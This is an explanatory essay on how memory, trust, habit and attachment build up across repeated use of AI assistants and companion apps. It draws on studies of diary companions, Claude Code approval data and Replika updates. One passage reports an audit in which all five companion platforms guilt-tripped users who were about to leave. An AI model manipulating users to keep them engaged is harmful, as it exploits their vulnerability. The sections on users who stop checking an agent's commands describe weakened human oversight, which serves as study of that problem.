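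They kept using it anyway. The number of sessions per day showed no clear trend across 1,093 sessions, although scheduled morning and evening check-ins helped keep it steady. Helpfulness ratings rose slightly, from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. But people's opening accounts of what had happened got shorter by about 3.4% a day, or roughly a third over the two weeks.

Some of this was learning by users, nine of whom described changing how they wrote to suit the companion. One deliberately wrote short openings because they had learned that the companion would ask follow-up questions. Another learned to name an emotion outright because the companion otherwise underestimated it. A third could not tell whether the model had improved or "I interacted with it better." These skills would survive if the company deleted all the data it held, so they are human-held continuity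 even in a product built around memory. Shorter messages didn't always reflect skill, though, since one participant shared less because the advice had become repetitive.

### More memory, but no more satisfaction

A product that remembers more is not necessarily more satisfying to use. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) ran an AI diary companion for four months with 40 users, who held 1,872 sessions with it. They randomly assigned each session one of seven levels of memory. At the lowest level, the companion had only a short summary of earlier conversations, while at the highest it also had everything the user had ever written to it.

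The extra memory raised the system's accuracy on standard tests with direct questions about past conversations from 19.7% with the summary to 70.1% with the full history, but users' satisfaction barely changed. The researchers excluded people who gave nearly the same rating every time and two whose entries were of doubtful quality. In the remaining data, satisfaction at each memory level differed from satisfaction with the summary alone by no more than 0.06 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of one user's ratings.

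One reason is that users seldom called on the companion's memory. The researchers found 147 clear cases of a user or the companion referring back to an earlier conversation, in about 3.5% of sessions. That count excludes any cases in which people relied on memory without saying so. The model also made poor use of the history it had. For example, when a user planned to relax with music the companion had recommended, the model had the full history available and replied that it hoped the music would bring calm and comfort, but mentioned none of the recommended artists. It named them when the researchers asked directly who they were. Across 72 moments when users referred back to something, the model's replies with the full history showed any memory of the topic only 22% of the time, although it answered 79% of direct questions about the same facts.

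When a reply picked up the reference, users were about half a standard deviation more satisfied with the session. That estimate comes from 48 sessions with 16 people, and the researchers did not control when the model succeeded. Perhaps the model found it easier to pick up a reference in conversations that were already going well. Still, the result suggests why extra storage did so little, since users cannot respond to information that never appears in a reply.

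Even the lowest memory level kept a summary, so the experiment does not test an assistant that forgets past conversations entirely. It also does not test how months with more or less memory would affect a relationship, because each user switched levels from session to session, and any lasting effect of a session with full memory would have carried over into later sessions with only the summary. Users could also read summaries of their past conversations before they began, which refreshed their own memory regardless of the companion's memory level.

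### How much a null result can rule out

A study can find no significant effect of memory even when there is one, because the effect may be too small for the study to detect. The smallest effect it can reliably detect depends on how many people took part and how much their answers varied. Akbulut and colleagues planned for about 380 people per group, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. They ended up with about 330, so they could easily have missed a much smaller difference.

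In the trial, closeness grew about 0.03 points a session faster with memory than without, with a margin of error of roughly 0.06 points either way. Memory could therefore have slowed the growth by about a fifth or sped it up by more than half. The trial gives much weaker evidence that memory adds nothing than that closeness grows without it, because the growth without memory was large compared with its margin of error.

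The larger British trial was more precise. It split participants in half by conversation topic, as it did by memory, and estimated the effects of topic to within two or three points on most of its 100-point scales. If memory had affected liking as much as warmth did, the trial would almost certainly have detected it, but it could have missed an effect of one or two points.

Researchers need an *equivalence test* to claim that memory makes no meaningful difference. They choose the smallest effect they would care about and check whether the data rule out anything that large. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Akbulut and colleagues describe such a test in their methods. The diary study's plan included equivalence tests with a threshold of 0.25 standard deviations. The study had about 190 usable sessions at each of the lowest and highest levels of memory, so the margin of error on the difference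 between them is roughly 0.2 standard deviations. That is enough to make a large benefit from the full history unlikely, but not a small one.

Both large trials paid participants for turning up, and over 90% of those who began the conversations completed the study. In ordinary use, people who are tired of repeating themselves can switch to another product or stop. The trials can therefore show how memory affects people who keep returning, but not how many would have returned without payment. If memory mainly affects whether people come back, the trials cannot detect that effect, even though the build-up of an assistant's influence depends on how often people return.

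The set tasks may also have made memory less useful than it is in everyday life. Akbulut and colleagues gave people a new topic each day, and in the British trial people picked from a list of 25. Someone dealing with the same illness or divorce for months has more reason to want an assistant that knows what happened last week.

Better models could also change the results, because a memory feature that did little in 2025 may do more when the model uses more of what is stored. The British trial used Llama 3.1, an older model, and the diary companion ran on a small one, GPT-4.1-mini. When Sumida and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the diary users' references to past conversations, it picked up 53% of them from the summary alone, compared with 24% for the original model.

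Finally, memory may take longer than a month to matter. By the last day of the five-day trial, the chatbot had only four earlier conversations to draw on. Some people have used companion apps for a year or more, so there is much more for the app to remember and for the user to miss if that memory disappears.

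## Trust and habit: checking less and returning by routine

By his fourth week, Owen sends letters without checking them because he trusts them to be right. When a complaint arrives, he opens the assistant out of habit before he looks at the repairs policy. Trust and habit form in different ways, and different events disturb them.

Researchers who study automation divide trust by its source. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general readiness to rely on machines. *Situational* trust depends on circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task or a lack of time. *Learned* trust comes from experience with a particular system. Owen may have had a trusting disposition when he started his job, and may still have it next year, but the assistant did not give it to him. Learned trust is the part that a session with the assistant can change and that Owen carries into the next one.

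### Counting successes and failures

In a simple model of learned trust, the user keeps count. Suppose someone has no idea whether an assistant's answers are any good, and starts as if they had already seen one good answer and one bad one. Their expected reliability, meaning the chance they give the next answer of being right, is

(good answers + 1) / (all answers + 2)

which starts at 1/2. Statisticians call this the Beta-Binomial model.

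After three good answers, expected reliability is 4/5, and one failure lowers it by 13 percentage points, to 4/6. After 50 good answers it is 51/52, and one failure lowers it by only about 2 points, to 51/53. Suppose Owen reads a letter carefully only when he expects less than 90% reliability. After 50 good letters, he would have to find five bad ones in a row before he started reading carefully again.

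A long record reduces the effect of a failure here because old answers count as much as new ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which compares ways of estimating a user's trust, includes a rule that gives recent answers more weight. Trust runs from −1 to 1, and each answer moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if the answer is right or towards −1 if it is wrong. If that fraction is a tenth, 50 right answers in a row raise trust from zero to 0.99, and one wrong answer then cuts it to 0.80. A long record of right answers does not make this drop smaller, although ten more right answers bring trust back to 0.93.

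*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared people with the counting rule. Its 240 participants used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, and the assistant's scripted answers had a fixed accuracy in each task. People's opinions of its accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribes, so trust of this kind builds and fades slowly. By contrast, research on what psychologists call algorithm aversion has found that a few visible mistakes put people off a program more than the count would justify.

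Participants also carried their opinions from one task to the next. Those who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, even though its accuracy differed between tasks. Similarly, a run of good letters about repairs could make Owen more likely to believe a guess about his colleague, although the letters are poor evidence that the guess is right.

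### Trust when nobody marks the answers

Both rules assume that the user finds out which answers were wrong. The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* also tested what happens when users don't. An AI adviser discussed five reasoning questions with each participant, arguing for one answer to each. Among participants who never saw the correct answers, the adviser persuaded 90% on the fifth question if it had been right on the first four, and 89% if it had been wrong on all four.

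Participants had been unsure about that last question. In another experiment, participants had answered the last question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, before the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Among those who had seen the correct answers to earlier questions, the adviser persuaded 67% if it had been right every time and 21% if it had been wrong every time. Among those who had not seen them, it persuaded 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be chance.

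Trust started high, although the researchers had expected people to be wary at first and gain trust over time. In the last experiment, on the first question, AI advisers won over 83% of the people who disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers. A perfect record raised the AI's figure only to 90%, which was not a significant increase. An exploratory comparison that better matched how often the adviser argued for the truth found a larger rise, from 74% to 90%. Either way, trust that starts this high has little room to grow, so experience can mainly reduce it.

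In one version of the experiment, the AI sent a one-line hint naming an answer instead of holding a conversation. Among people who saw the correct answers, 25% followed the last hint if the earlier ones had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. A fixed line of text can't draw on earlier questions, so the difference must have come from what participants remembered. They answered all five questions in one sitting, though, so the experiment does not show how long such trust lasts.

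### Fewer checks, more missed errors

Owen learns how well the assistant is doing mostly by checking its letters himself. Unless a tenant complains, he counts every unchecked letter as a success, so the less he checks, the better the assistant's record looks. His trust can therefore stay high even if the letters contain errors. Researchers call reduced monitoring of a machine that usually works *automation complacency*.

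It can cancel out an improvement in the model. The table shows the results for 100 letters, assuming Owen finds every error in the letters he checks.

| Model and checking | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 80 letters checked at random | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Better model, 30 letters checked at random | 3 | About 1 | About 2 |
| Better model, 30 riskiest letters checked | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

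With the better model and random checks, twice as many errors reach tenants. Owen used to catch four errors and now catches one, so the new model seems to him about four times as reliable, although its error rate has fallen by only two-fifths. To miss only one error, he would still have to check two-thirds of the letters.

The last row assumes that Owen can tell which letters are risky, and that the 30 he picks contain 80% of the errors. He then checks far less than he used to and still misses fewer errors. How much someone checks is therefore a poor guide to how well they supervise. Even random checking might be reasonable, since Owen saves 50 checks for each extra error he misses. That depends on whether the errors are minor, such as a misspelt street name, or serious, such as one that leaves a boiler unrepaired in January.

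### Programmers who stop approving each step

Some of the best data on how checking changes in ordinary work come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. At the time of the study, it asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, stopping it partway through about 9% of its turns, compared with about 5% for new users.

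The automatic approvals look like complacency, but Anthropic reads them, together with the rise in interruptions, as a change of method in which experienced users stop approving each step in advance and watch the work, intervening when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is weak evidence for this, because someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it and so has less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also aren't about catching mistakes. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

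The figures may not show individuals changing. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to hand over control from the start. Manual approval was also the default, so some of the rise may come from users finding the setting they already wanted.

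Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, provides better evidence that people can hand over more and still supervise well. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off about 12 actions when the user showed expert knowledge of the subject, compared with five for novices. Sessions rated intermediate or above also met the strictest test of success about twice as often as novice ones.

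But this is expertise in the subject, not experience with the tool. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. The model's expertise rating was also based on what users asked Claude to verify, so it partly reflected how well they supervised Claude.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gave stronger evidence that users become complacent. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take another action, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This difference could mean that they check most carefully where it matters, since most commands are harmless and a bad plan can waste hours. To test whether people were reading the requests, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused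 it, and the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published this test to promote an automated check that replaces the requests, and the testers had less to lose than most users because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the drop is what one would expect if a long run of harmless requests wears down attention. Most of the inattention was present early on, when more than four-fifths of testers already approved the dangerous command. The test also measured attention only within a session, so it doesn't show whether people are alert again the next morning.

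The data suggest that users keep some control over plans but pay very little attention to individual commands. Whether that is safe depends on where the serious mistakes occur. To find out, researchers would need to know what share of Claude's mistakes new and experienced users catch, which is harder to measure than how often they click "approve".

Users no longer need to renew some of this trust. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request for approval. The rule stays in a settings file until someone removes it, so one decision can apply to hundreds of later sessions. Since August, new sessions on the main individual and team plans have used the automated check by default, so new users give up step-by-step approval before they have had time to develop trust.

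### Trust over several weeks

Studies that follow people for longer find that trust does not always rise steadily with use. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and again after a 10-day project with it. After the lecture, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, 39% said it had risen since the lecture and 37% said it had fallen.

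Students whose trust rose mentioned correct code more often than anything else, while those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code and the need for a competent programmer to step in. The survey statement closest to complacency was about believing Copilot's output even when not certain it was correct. Average agreement with it hardly changed, from 2.42 out of 5 at the start to 2.55 at the end. Bad code often fails when someone runs it, so programming gives more feedback than most work, and these students had better chances to learn from mistakes than Owen does.

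People's attitudes to a social chatbot also changed in different ways. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 young adults in Sweden and Norway who used My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, for four weeks in 2024. Some found it easier to turn to over time. Others grew more critical of its accuracy, adverts or handling of their data, and several planned to stop using it.

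A third study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), comes closer to the lock-in story. It surveyed people in three waves and suggests that their trust in AI for complex technical tasks may have outgrown their ability to verify its work. Differences in feedback could reconcile the three studies, since people who can't test an AI's work have little reason to trust it less. Unlike the persuasion experiments, however, none of the three varied the feedback.

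### When a new model takes over

Developers often replace their models and may keep the same product name. A good record with the old model is then weaker evidence about the new one, but a user who goes on counting as before gives it full weight. Suppose Owen has seen 50 good letters when an update brings in a model that gets one letter in five wrong. Even if he checks the next 50 letters and finds all ten bad ones, he will estimate its reliability at 91/102, or 89%, because he still counts the old model's letters. A colleague who had seen only the second 50 would estimate 41/52, or 79%, close to the true 80%.

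There is some evidence that users keep trusting an AI system after it changes. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites an earlier study in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update made it perform worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users may defer to an updated system because they assume the newest version must be better, and that they adapt more slowly when they can't tell how its reasoning has changed.

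The Claude Code data are consistent with trust passing between versions. From October 2025 to January 2026, the longest stretches of work between interventions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and the growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic suggests one reason was users' growing trust in the tool. If so, the trust was in the product more than in any one model. But the figures describe only the longest 0.1% of turns, and both the users and their projects were changing at the time. Nobody asked the users whether they trusted each new model as much as the last.

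### Returning by routine

A *habit* is a response that a cue triggers because the person has often responded that way in the same circumstances. Owen's cue is a new complaint, and his response is to open the assistant. He can do this without deciding to, expecting a good letter or enjoying the process. In the four-week British trial, almost a quarter of participants came to like their chatbot less but miss it more.

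Habit can therefore outlast trust. A bad letter may change what Owen expects without changing what he does when the next complaint comes in. He might also stop using the assistant while still thinking well of it, if the housing association moved its complaints to a phone line and so removed the cue.

The stock model also describes habit, since past use builds up the stock and the stock leads to more use. Suppose the values of r and b that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated for phone apps applied to Owen, whose work alone would lead him to open the assistant 10 times every three weeks. He would open it 10 times in the first three-week period, 13 in the second and 16 in the third, and level off at about 19. If the drafts then became useless to him, he would return out of habit alone about nine times in the next period, six in the one after that, and then four. However, estimates for social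 media may not apply to a tool for writing letters.

### Habits in chat logs

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used records of real conversations to study whether people keep changing as they gain experience. The records covered 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024 and had not used it in the three months before. They found very little change between the first and last quarters of each person's active days. Messages became 6% to 10% more complex, judged by sentence length. The share of conversations in which people completed their task rose by at most 2%, on a measure about which human raters often disagreed.

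Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much over the same six months. Simple factual questions, for example, fell from 62% of conversations to 49%. The group changed mainly because newcomers used Copilot differently from earlier users. The differences between light and heavy users were larger, about ten times the typical change within a person, and were already visible in people's early conversations. Comparing the two groups at a single moment could easily lead someone to conclude that practice had turned light users into heavy ones. Comparing new and experienced users of Claude Code could lead to the same mistake.

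The number of different purposes and subjects that individual Copilot users brought to it did fall, by roughly 10% to 30%, between the first quarter of their active days and the last. They seem to have tried several uses and kept the ones that suited them.

Habits of wording settle even faster. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 users from 2023 and 2024. They used WildChat, a collection of chats by people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. They looked only at the opening message of each session and separated the task from the words around it, such as "please" or "can you". The model has not yet replied at that point, so any continuity in the wording comes from the user.

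People brought about two new kinds of task for every three sessions, but within about five sessions they had settled on two to four ways of asking. They also tended to reuse wording from those first five sessions. People who had used "please" in them used it in 29% of their later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Across 13 words and phrases, people who used an expression early were about 6 to 49 times more likely to use it later than people who hadn't. For a comma or the letter "b", included for comparison, the ratio was only about 2.

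These ratios show persistence, but they don't show that the early sessions caused it. A polite person writes "please" in the first week and in the fiftieth, and would do the same in an email. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for this by giving each user a personal baseline in their statistical model. But whether someone used a word early on is also fixed for each person, so the model can't cleanly separate the effect of early sessions from personality. The same problem affects their finding that people with more varied early wording kept using the chatbot longer, since those people may have had more uses for it.

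There is better evidence that users form routines over time. Each person's opening messages grew more alike from one session to the next, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the sessions. Different users' messages did not grow more alike, so users were settling into personal routines rather than a common style.

The routines also depended on cues, such as a need for emotional support or a visible change of model. People's wording differed most from their usual style when they wanted emotional support. When 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again, about as much as new users do. They had chosen to try the new model, so an unannounced update might not have had the same effect.

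In the stock model, habits like these have an r close to 1, so they persist, and a g that falls almost to zero after the first few sessions, so they soon stop accumulating. This counts against steady compounding, at least in how people use assistants. If every session made the next one's effect larger, Copilot's heaviest users should have moved further and further from where they began, but on average they barely moved. Large individual changes in opposite directions could still cancel out in the average, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge.

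Both sets of logs come from earlier products, which could do much less than current assistants, so people had fewer reasons to hand over whole jobs. WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they most resemble Copilot's heaviest users, and that many messages in the wider collection are templates of the kind a program would send. WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled IP address, which several people may share. Some of the recurring wording may therefore be pasted text or the work of more than one person.

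The Copilot analysis also ordered each person's active days without measuring the gaps between them, so it would not show a habit that brought someone back every two days instead of every week. Chat logs also don't record what people do with a reply. Owen's requests in his fourth week could look exactly like those from his first, even though he no longer checks the letters, which used to take him twenty minutes.

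## Bonds with companion apps over months and after resets

Owen would switch to another assistant if it wrote better letters, but many users of companion apps want one particular character. Some grieve when an update changes that character, even though the app still works. This affection is another thing people can carry from one session to the next. Companies have tested, usually unintentionally, how much this affection depends on them by changing or closing products people were fond of.

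### How closeness develops

According to social penetration theory, friends grow close by revealing more about themselves over repeated meetings. A chatbot has no private life to reveal, but it can respond well to what the user says. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which closeness came mainly from feeling understood and validated. A companion app is also available at any hour and never seems tired of the subject, so someone who found comfort in it on one bad night has a reason to open it on the next.

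The user also gets to know the companion's character. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) argues that a consistent persona lets people predict how a companion will react, which helps trust and affection to form. The user can still know what sort of joke to expect even if the software has no record of last month's jokes.

Companion apps themselves create some of the pull to keep using them. The Harvard D3 Institute describes an audit of five major companion platforms. When a user was about to leave, all five used what De Freitas calls emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for going.

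Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, tested how much of a bond people bring to a new chatbot. They surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a plain bot built on GPT-4.1. Its instructions were little more than to be a companion, listen and keep its replies short. Participants rated it on the same seven-point scales they had used for their own companions.

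| How far the new bot fell below people's own companions | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Expected distress if it were taken away | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

After a single conversation, people were already almost as attached to the new bot as to their own companion, and those who rated their own companion highly tended to rate the bot highly too. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to expectations carried over from the earlier relationship. If they are right, a user can transfer part of a bond to a different product. But people who give high ratings on every questionnaire would also produce some of this pattern.

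Intensity, measured on a scale that included whether the companion was irreplaceable, transferred much less well. The gaps in intensity and expected distress barely closed in four weeks.

Hwang and colleagues predict that most of the gaps would close after another two to four chats. They based this on a U-shaped curve fitted to four weekly points, and such a curve rises ever faster after its low point. Only 84 people remained in the fourth week, and those who liked the bot least may have left. From the second week the bot also received the text of earlier chats, so only the first week's ratings, given when it had nothing to remember, bear on how people would respond to a bot that forgets.

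### A year on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to characters such as fictional heroes, mentors and romantic partners, many of them written by other users. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used the app for more than a month, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured intensity of use (time spent and how far chatbots had become part of daily life), use for companionship, and willingness to disclose personal matters.

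About a quarter of those who came back, 108 people, had stopped using the chatbots. Among the other 331, the number who described their relationship with chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But more of them also described several kinds of use, so some of the rise may reflect fuller answers. The share who described a chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner hardly changed, from 3.3% to 3.6%.

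People who used chatbots more intensively than others at the first survey tended to do so a year later, but the differences between users shrank by more than half. Someone whose intensity was one standard deviation above average at the first survey was, other things being equal, 0.43 standard deviations above average at the second. If use were compounding strongly, the gap between heavy users and the rest should have grown.

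Zhang and colleagues describe the different kinds of engagement as reinforcing one another. People who used chatbots intensively at first later used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them. Mutual reinforcement would also require companionship and disclosure to increase later use, and the evidence for that is weaker. Early disclosure did not predict more intense use a year later. Early companionship did when measured by people's stated main purpose, but not when measured by how they described the relationship. People who came for companionship were also no more likely to still be using chatbots after a year, whereas each standard deviation of early intensity nearly doubled the odds of staying.

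Zhang and colleagues' main claim is about well-being, which they measured with six questions on matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. People who kept up more intense use reported lower well-being at the second survey, after the researchers adjusted for their well-being at the first. They also spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others were less happy. The researchers conclude that chatbots may displace human company and that this mainly explains the link between intense use and lower well-being.

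By the researchers' own estimates, displacement plays a smaller part. For all three measures of engagement, time spent with other people explained less than a third of the link with well-being. The rest was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for that time, but a nonsignificant effect can still be larger than a significant one. All of these effects were small. Each additional standard deviation of intensity at the second survey was associated with well-being about 0.08 standard deviations lower, and time with other people accounted for 0.02 of that.

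The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use and well-being. Suppose a user's partner moves out between the surveys. She sees fewer people, feels worse and talks to a chatbot more. Her answers would fit the displacement account even if the chatbot had no effect on her, and adjusting for how she felt a year earlier doesn't remove this problem. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need either an experiment or at least one more survey between the two, with in-person contact measured every time.

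In a further check that points the same way, Zhang and colleagues replaced later use with a blend of earlier and later use. The link with well-being weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier survey. Recent use may matter more than use a year ago, but the same pattern would appear if unhappiness led people to use the app. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports a similar ambiguity in Reddit data, where Replika users wrote more about relationships but also showed more signs of loneliness and depression than comparison groups.

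The study also lost 63% of its original participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. At the start, those who returned had used chatbots less intensively and been less happy than those who dropped out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the study still provides the least information about the heaviest users, whose bonds might have grown most.

### What Character.AI remembered

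Character.AI gained several memory features while the study was running, so none of this shows what happens with a product that forgets. In May 2025 it gave every user a space for key facts about themselves or a character, though Wang (2025) notes in *Character.AI Enhances User Experience with Chat Memories Feature* that it did not guarantee perfect recall. The space held only 400 characters, according to RoboRhythms' *Character AI Adds Chat Memories*, and the user had to fill it in. Paying subscribers could already pin messages and had memories that the software saved automatically. Blockchain News describes a later feature called Facts, which automatically collects details about characters and their relationships.

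Accounts differ on what happened in an ordinary new chat. The software company Flowith published two guides on the same day in 2026. In one, it wrote that each new conversation starts fresh, and in the other it described characters that refer back to conversations from months earlier. Both could be true, since reopening an old chat brings its recent text back into the context window, while starting a new one may not.

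The character persists either way, because its creator writes a definition covering its personality, background and way of speaking, and the software supplies that definition in every chat. A user can therefore know a character very well even when it has no information about her. The bonds in the year-long study could depend on the user's memory, the software's memory or this fixed definition, and the surveys can't separate the three. In the four-week British trial, which switched memory on and off, a chatbot's warmth mattered much more than its memory.

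### When the character changes

An update can separate these sources of continuity by changing how a character behaves while leaving the user's memories and the app's stored facts in place. Replika made such a change in February 2023. Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children, and the company responded by removing erotic role play worldwide. Companions that had flirted the day before now said "let's change the subject" instead.

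De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The change in tone did not appear in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update. The share of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had labelled as sad. Of these, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 described losing it altogether.

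The tone stayed unusually negative on almost every day until the data ended, nearly a month after the update. In late March the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version, so nobody can tell from this case how long the grief would have lasted.

A later paper by De Freitas and colleagues also covered ChatGPT's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, which many users experienced as a loss of warmth. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users of each app wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. The ChatGPT users had lost their chatbot's manner of speaking but not the memories saved in their accounts, which replacing a model doesn't erase.

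Grief of this kind shows that users held something from earlier sessions. A person who installed Replika the day after the update had no lost companion to miss, although the software now treated new and existing users the same way. But the bond also depended on the product behaving as the user remembered, and the company could change that overnight. Trust seems less tied to a particular version, since programmers went on giving Claude Code longer stretches of work as one model replaced another.

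De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments to find out which changes matter. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those whose imagined companion turned cold gave an average mourning score of 51 out of 100, compared with 8 when it stayed the same. When users could return to the old version, the score for a cold companion fell to 39. In a second experiment, the score was 21 for an update that made the companion better at language and 40 for one that let it talk to thousands more users and fall in love with hundreds of them. Participants agreed that both updates were technical improvements. These scores measure how people expect to feel, and people often overestimate how upset they will be.

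When a companion app closes, users lose the product as well as the persona. After Soulmate shut down in 2023, users told Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, that they felt deep grief, but made clear that they knew the bot was not a person, according to Scientific American. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that companions have no natural end point and that users are exposed to the company's decision to discontinue them. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn found in *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) that how people take the loss depends partly on whether they think it is final. Some don't accept that it is, and *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who try to preserve a companion with saved instructions or by moving to another platform.

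Public protest can exaggerate how common such bonds are. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* covers an analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Only about 27% showed emotional attachment, and according to the study, the protest became collective mainly because users were forced to switch. People who post on Reddit about a companion are also likely to be among its most devoted users. De Freitas expects their reactions to be more extreme than average, and acknowledges that having fewer friends offline may explain some of these reactions.

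### Attachment, addiction or neither

It is disputed whether the terms psychologists use for human bonds apply to these ones. In attachment theory, a person is attached to someone if they want to stay close to them, turn to them when distressed, feel secure enough with their support to explore the world, and suffer when separated. Liking someone and seeing them every day is not enough. Behavioural addiction also has a strict meaning, which involves losing control over an activity, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite real harm.

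A 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, checked 12 studies of robots and chatbots against these definitions. Dolan, in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, summarises its conclusion that people form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction. The reviewers also object that researchers often confuse companionship, reliance and disorder, and treat animal-shaped care robots as equivalent to chatbots.

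De Freitas is more willing to use the word "attachment". Boles reports that he doesn't consider attachment to an AI a problem in itself, and thinks it can give people a sense of security and support. His data fit some of the four markers of attachment better than others. The reactions to updates are good evidence of distress at separation, and many users clearly turn to companions for comfort. Neither the forum posts nor the surveys show people using a companion as a secure base from which to try new things. Even the evidence of distress should be interpreted with caution. When De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine various losses, the users' scores for mourning were 64 out of 100 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand name. The brand score means either that people can be deeply attached to a brand or that answers in the middle of the scale don't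 mean very much.

The review covers work from 2010 to 2025, so it leaves out the year-long Character.AI study and the 2026 paper on updates. The reviewers had lost the records of their original search and describe their set of studies as incomplete. They conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated attachment or addiction to the required standard, which leaves open how many cases there are.

Some people have lost control of their use of AI companions. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes Abbey, a single mother who considers herself married to a companion in ChatGPT and is working with a therapist to cut her use from 15 hours a day to eight. One case can't show how common the problem is, and surveys, which reach more people, usually measure something milder. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025) cites a survey of 123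 Replika users in which those with better relationships with the app also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal. Part of that result would arise simply because people miss something good when it is gone.

A bond can carry influence between sessions without meeting either definition. Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, reports a study in which the bond rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotion. Habit and trust are enough to bring someone back. The definitions matter more for deciding who needs help and whether to write laws about these bonds.

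### Rules that interrupt the user

Several governments have begun to require companion apps to remind users that they are talking to an AI or to take a break. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires both reminders at least every three hours when the company knows that the user is a minor. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to tell users of all ages that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice need not be given more than once a day. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that called for a reminder to pause after two hours and warnings to users who show signs of excessive dependence.

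A bond can form over many short sessions that are never long enough to trigger a timer. At the start of the Character.AI study, the average answer on daily use fell between "10 to 30 minutes" and "31 to 60 minutes". Someone who talks to a companion for half an hour every night would never see a three-hour reminder, however much they came to depend on the companion.

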